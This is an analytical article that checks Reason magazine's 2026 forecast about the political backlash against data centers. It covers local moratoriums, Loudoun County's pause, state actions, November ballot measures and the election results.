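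All of this happened before Reason's article of May 7, so it can't confirm the forecast. The main later figure is McLaren's estimate that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. That is about half of Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter, but the earlier total includes delays, so the drop doesn't show that opposition eased. Big companies also kept giving up contested sites. Residents and elected officials had been fighting Amazon's plans for data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, Virginia, and the company dropped them in October (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

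### Local moratoriums

The clearest count of local moratoriums comes from Ohio, which had 125 by the November election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). The national total must be higher, since counties in at least Utah, Maryland and Virginia also adopted pauses. Without a matching figure for May, we can't tell how many of Ohio's 125 are new, but many of the pauses elsewhere came after Reason's article.

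In Maryland, Montgomery County stopped taking new permit applications in June for six months, and its council was soon considering an extension to 18 months and a cap on size. Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium in early July. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a guide for Washington-area developers by the law firm Venable, reports that Frederick and Baltimore counties had also paused projects. Opponents of a data center zone in Frederick County had collected 21,029 signatures to seek a referendum, which required 15,611 valid ones.

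A moratorium can be much weaker than a ban. Some officials use the time to write rules and then let construction resume, while others replace the moratorium with something stricter, as Box Elder County did in December. Counting moratoriums also gives a village with no proposals the same weight as a county with dozens, so Loudoun County's decision in November may matter more than any of the totals.

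### Loudoun County's pause

Britschgi relied on Loudoun County more than any other in his defense of data centers. On November 18, Cornfield (2026) reported in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* that the county's supervisors had voted to delay approvals for data centers and electrical substations for a year.

The pause followed several smaller steps. The county ended by-right approval in 2025, then began revising its rules on location, noise, building heights and on-site power, a revision due to finish in 2027. In July 2026 officials said they were considering a pause on all new applications. In early September the supervisors considered a plan to stop 23 projects that the 2025 change had not affected, but they postponed the vote, according to *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026). Later that month, neighboring Prince William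 County voted unanimously to end automatic approvals.

The taxes that data centers pay were not enough to stop Loudoun County from moving to pause new ones. Supervisor Briskman, who had pushed for tighter rules for years, said residents were "tired of the visual and noise impacts" and worried about utility costs and air quality, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*.

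The decision supports Reason's forecast, but, like the end of by-right approval, it is some evidence against Britschgi's view that data centers are easy to live near. Loudoun's residents may simply want no more of them. The county already has more than 250, so it gives up less by refusing another than Box Elder County would by refusing its first big campus.

The pause also doesn't stop projects the county has already approved. *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*, from the news site NOTUS, describes a region of Northern Virginia with more than 300 data centers and about 200 more expected.

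### Statehouses

State governments restricted data centers less than local ones did. Sightline tracked more than ten new state moratorium proposals in one month early in the year, but few became law. In the spring, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium until 2027 on new data centers needing 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Vermont's governor also vetoed data center legislation, and a moratorium proposal failed in Oklahoma.

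New York adopted a one-year moratorium under Governor Kathy Hochul. Reason complained that it "buys time for the state to create a convoluted regulatory regime." That worry is fair, though a state needs some time to write rules of any kind.

Texas is a stronger sign of the change because its leaders had been courting the industry. In August Governor Greg Abbott announced what the Reason newsletter *Data Center Savior* (Wolfe, 2026) called a moratorium on data centers. More Perfect Union, the outlet behind the Tremonton video, describes it more narrowly in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) as a pause on new power grid connections during an audit. A developer with its own power plant could presumably still build.

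Other Republicans changed their positions too. Wolfe lists Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, who called for a moratorium, and Byron Donalds, its nominee for governor of Florida, who promised to "protect" the state from data centers. City Journal's *The Rise of the “Tough on Data Centers” Politician* (2026) described a similar response from pro-growth governors "from Texas to Pennsylvania."

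### The November ballot

In early April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures for the year, in four states. On November 3 alone, voters decided 41 in ten states. Some of that increase is normal, because most measures qualify for the ballot after April, but 41 is still a lot of local votes on one kind of building.

Voters had shown opposition to data centers before November. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 66 to 34 percent to require voter approval for large tax-increment districts, which use a development's future taxes to pay for its roads and pipes. In June, Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86 to 14 percent, blocking at least one that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

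Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, gives these results for November:

| State | Measures | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Approved bans or restrictions |
| Illinois | 7 | Backed moratoriums or limits, or voted against allowing data centers |
| California | 1 | Approved a ban |
| Florida | 1 | Prohibited new data centers |
| Nevada | 1 | Refused to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area |
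| New Jersey | 1 | Opposed data centers in an advisory vote |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Required voter approval for some developments over $450 million |
| North Dakota | 1 | Rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers |

The Wisconsin measure is narrower than Trapnell suggests. He writes that it covers "any development" above $450 million, but Ballotpedia describes it as applying only to one undeveloped site in Janesville.

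The published totals differ slightly. Trapnell counts one defeat for the opponents of data centers, in Harwood, North Dakota, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two. Slade and colleagues counted 47 measures a week after the election. They wrote that all but one had passed, with eight still being counted, but also that 44 had passed. None of these tallies is an official canvass, but in all of them opponents won more than nine in ten measures. Donaldson (2026), in *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck*, confirmed three weeks later that all 21 Ohio measures had passed.

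Several of the Ohio measures ban data centers using more than 25 megawatts, which would exclude the average American data center. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright. Reason noted that many of the places that approved bans had no data centers and no plans for any, which limits how much construction the votes will stop. The bans can still make sense, because a town has far more control before a developer arrives, as Box Elder County found out.

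By Slade and colleagues' count, about 77 percent of the votes in these contests went to the restrictive side. But only 265,967 votes were cast, fewer than 6,000 per measure on average, and the places were not a random sample, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. An October poll by Bowling Green State University, in which 71 percent of residents favored a temporary ban on new data centers, is a better guide to Ohio as a whole.

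### Was it a data center election?

Britschgi thinks it was. The day after the vote, he cited exit polls in which a majority of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. An NBC News poll in October had found that only 3 percent considered them the country's most important issue. The results are compatible because a voter can name many major factors but only one most important issue. The exit polls show that voters were thinking about data centers, but not that the issue changed many votes.

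The results for candidates are also mixed. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate statewide moratorium, beat Abbott. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. In an August memo to AI companies, obtained by Axios, the Republican Senate campaign committee had warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, other politicians would "not go near the next one."

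However, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi argues that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to try the message. But if he counts victories by critics of data centers as evidence that the issue mattered, he needs a better reason to discount the poor results of candidates who advertised on it. He concedes that it would be "silly" to attribute such a lopsided election to one issue, given how unpopular President Trump and his party were.

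More Perfect Union found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had campaigned for a national moratorium, and six winning candidates for governor who supported one. It doesn't say how many candidates with the same position lost, so its list doesn't show whether the position helped. The Iron County commissioner, who supported data centers, still won narrowly in Utah's June primaries.

### The federal moratorium

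Reason wrote in May that a national moratorium seemed "unlikely to go anywhere," and by early December Congress had not passed one. The 47 supporters on More Perfect Union's list would make up less than a tenth of the two chambers combined. Others may vote for a moratorium without having campaigned on it, but Trump could veto the bill. He signed an order in 2025 to speed up permits for data centers and still promotes them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

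The forecast could look worse in a few years if a president who opposes data centers takes office. The federal government could instead override local bans. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell told Bloomberg Law in June that the country would not refuse to build data centers because "It's too important." The article, which Bracewell (2026) summarized, cited earlier fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents. Reason's writers noted that states had successfully overridden local limits on housing, but thought data centers were too unpopular for states to do the same with them.

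### How Reason's argument changed

In November Britschgi still defended data centers, writing that Trump was right about their benefits and calling the opposition a "moral panic." In May he had blamed the opposition on NIMBY feeling and "generalized techphobia," but he now wrote that voters' main concern was electricity prices and that anger about data centers was adding to a wider anger about the cost of living.

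This is a bigger change than Britschgi acknowledges. Fear of a higher power bill is specific, and regulators can address it, for example by making data centers pay for the equipment they need. If prices are the main concern, his pessimism about persuasion was at least partly misplaced. Bills in the mid-Atlantic did go up partly because of data centers, so some of the voters worried about prices are right, though he might answer that voters in most of the country are wrong about prices and still won't listen.

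His colleague Liz Wolfe was more sympathetic to the opponents in August. She wrote that households could end up paying to improve the grid for AI companies, and that a huge data center could strain a grid badly enough to cause outages. She also thought one could "perhaps understand" why people who hear that AI may make their work obsolete don't feel like accommodating it. She proposed a more resilient grid, which would let more communities accept data centers, though she doubted politicians would deliver it.

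Other Reason articles criticized the industry's own side, whose conduct the magazine's writers had come to believe could make the political backlash worse. One warned supporters of AI against "paranoia and bad faith," and another argued that the few people who defend data centers often misunderstand their benefits. In November the magazine objected to online mockery of an anti-data-center activist, arguing that it let the politicians who were actually blocking projects "off the hook."

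### What the backlash has not stopped

Developers kept building on a large scale. Slade and colleagues report that Texas overtook Virginia in data center growth in August, the same month Abbott announced his pause. In *Data Centers in Loudoun*, the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that wants stricter limits, quotes a boast from the county's economic development department that Loudoun has had data center construction every day for more than 14 years. The new pause won't end that streak soon if the approved projects go ahead.

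Many attempts to block data centers also failed before reaching voters. Opponents in Ohio needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 for a state constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts. They missed the 2026 ballot, according to *Ohio Proposed Constitutional Amendment to Ban Data Centers* (Henry, 2026). Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, gathered about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, a dispute much like the one in Box Elder County.

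These failures reflect the difficulty of changing the law more than the level of public support. A statewide petition takes money and organization, and opponents in Ohio had far more success one town at a time. They are now trying a bigger city, Columbus, which has let a campaign start collecting the more than 12,000 signatures it needs to put a ban on large data centers before voters in 2027, according to *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027* (Shillcock, 2026). *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (Pirani, 2026) reports that the industry said after the November votes that it would work to earn local trust in Ohio.
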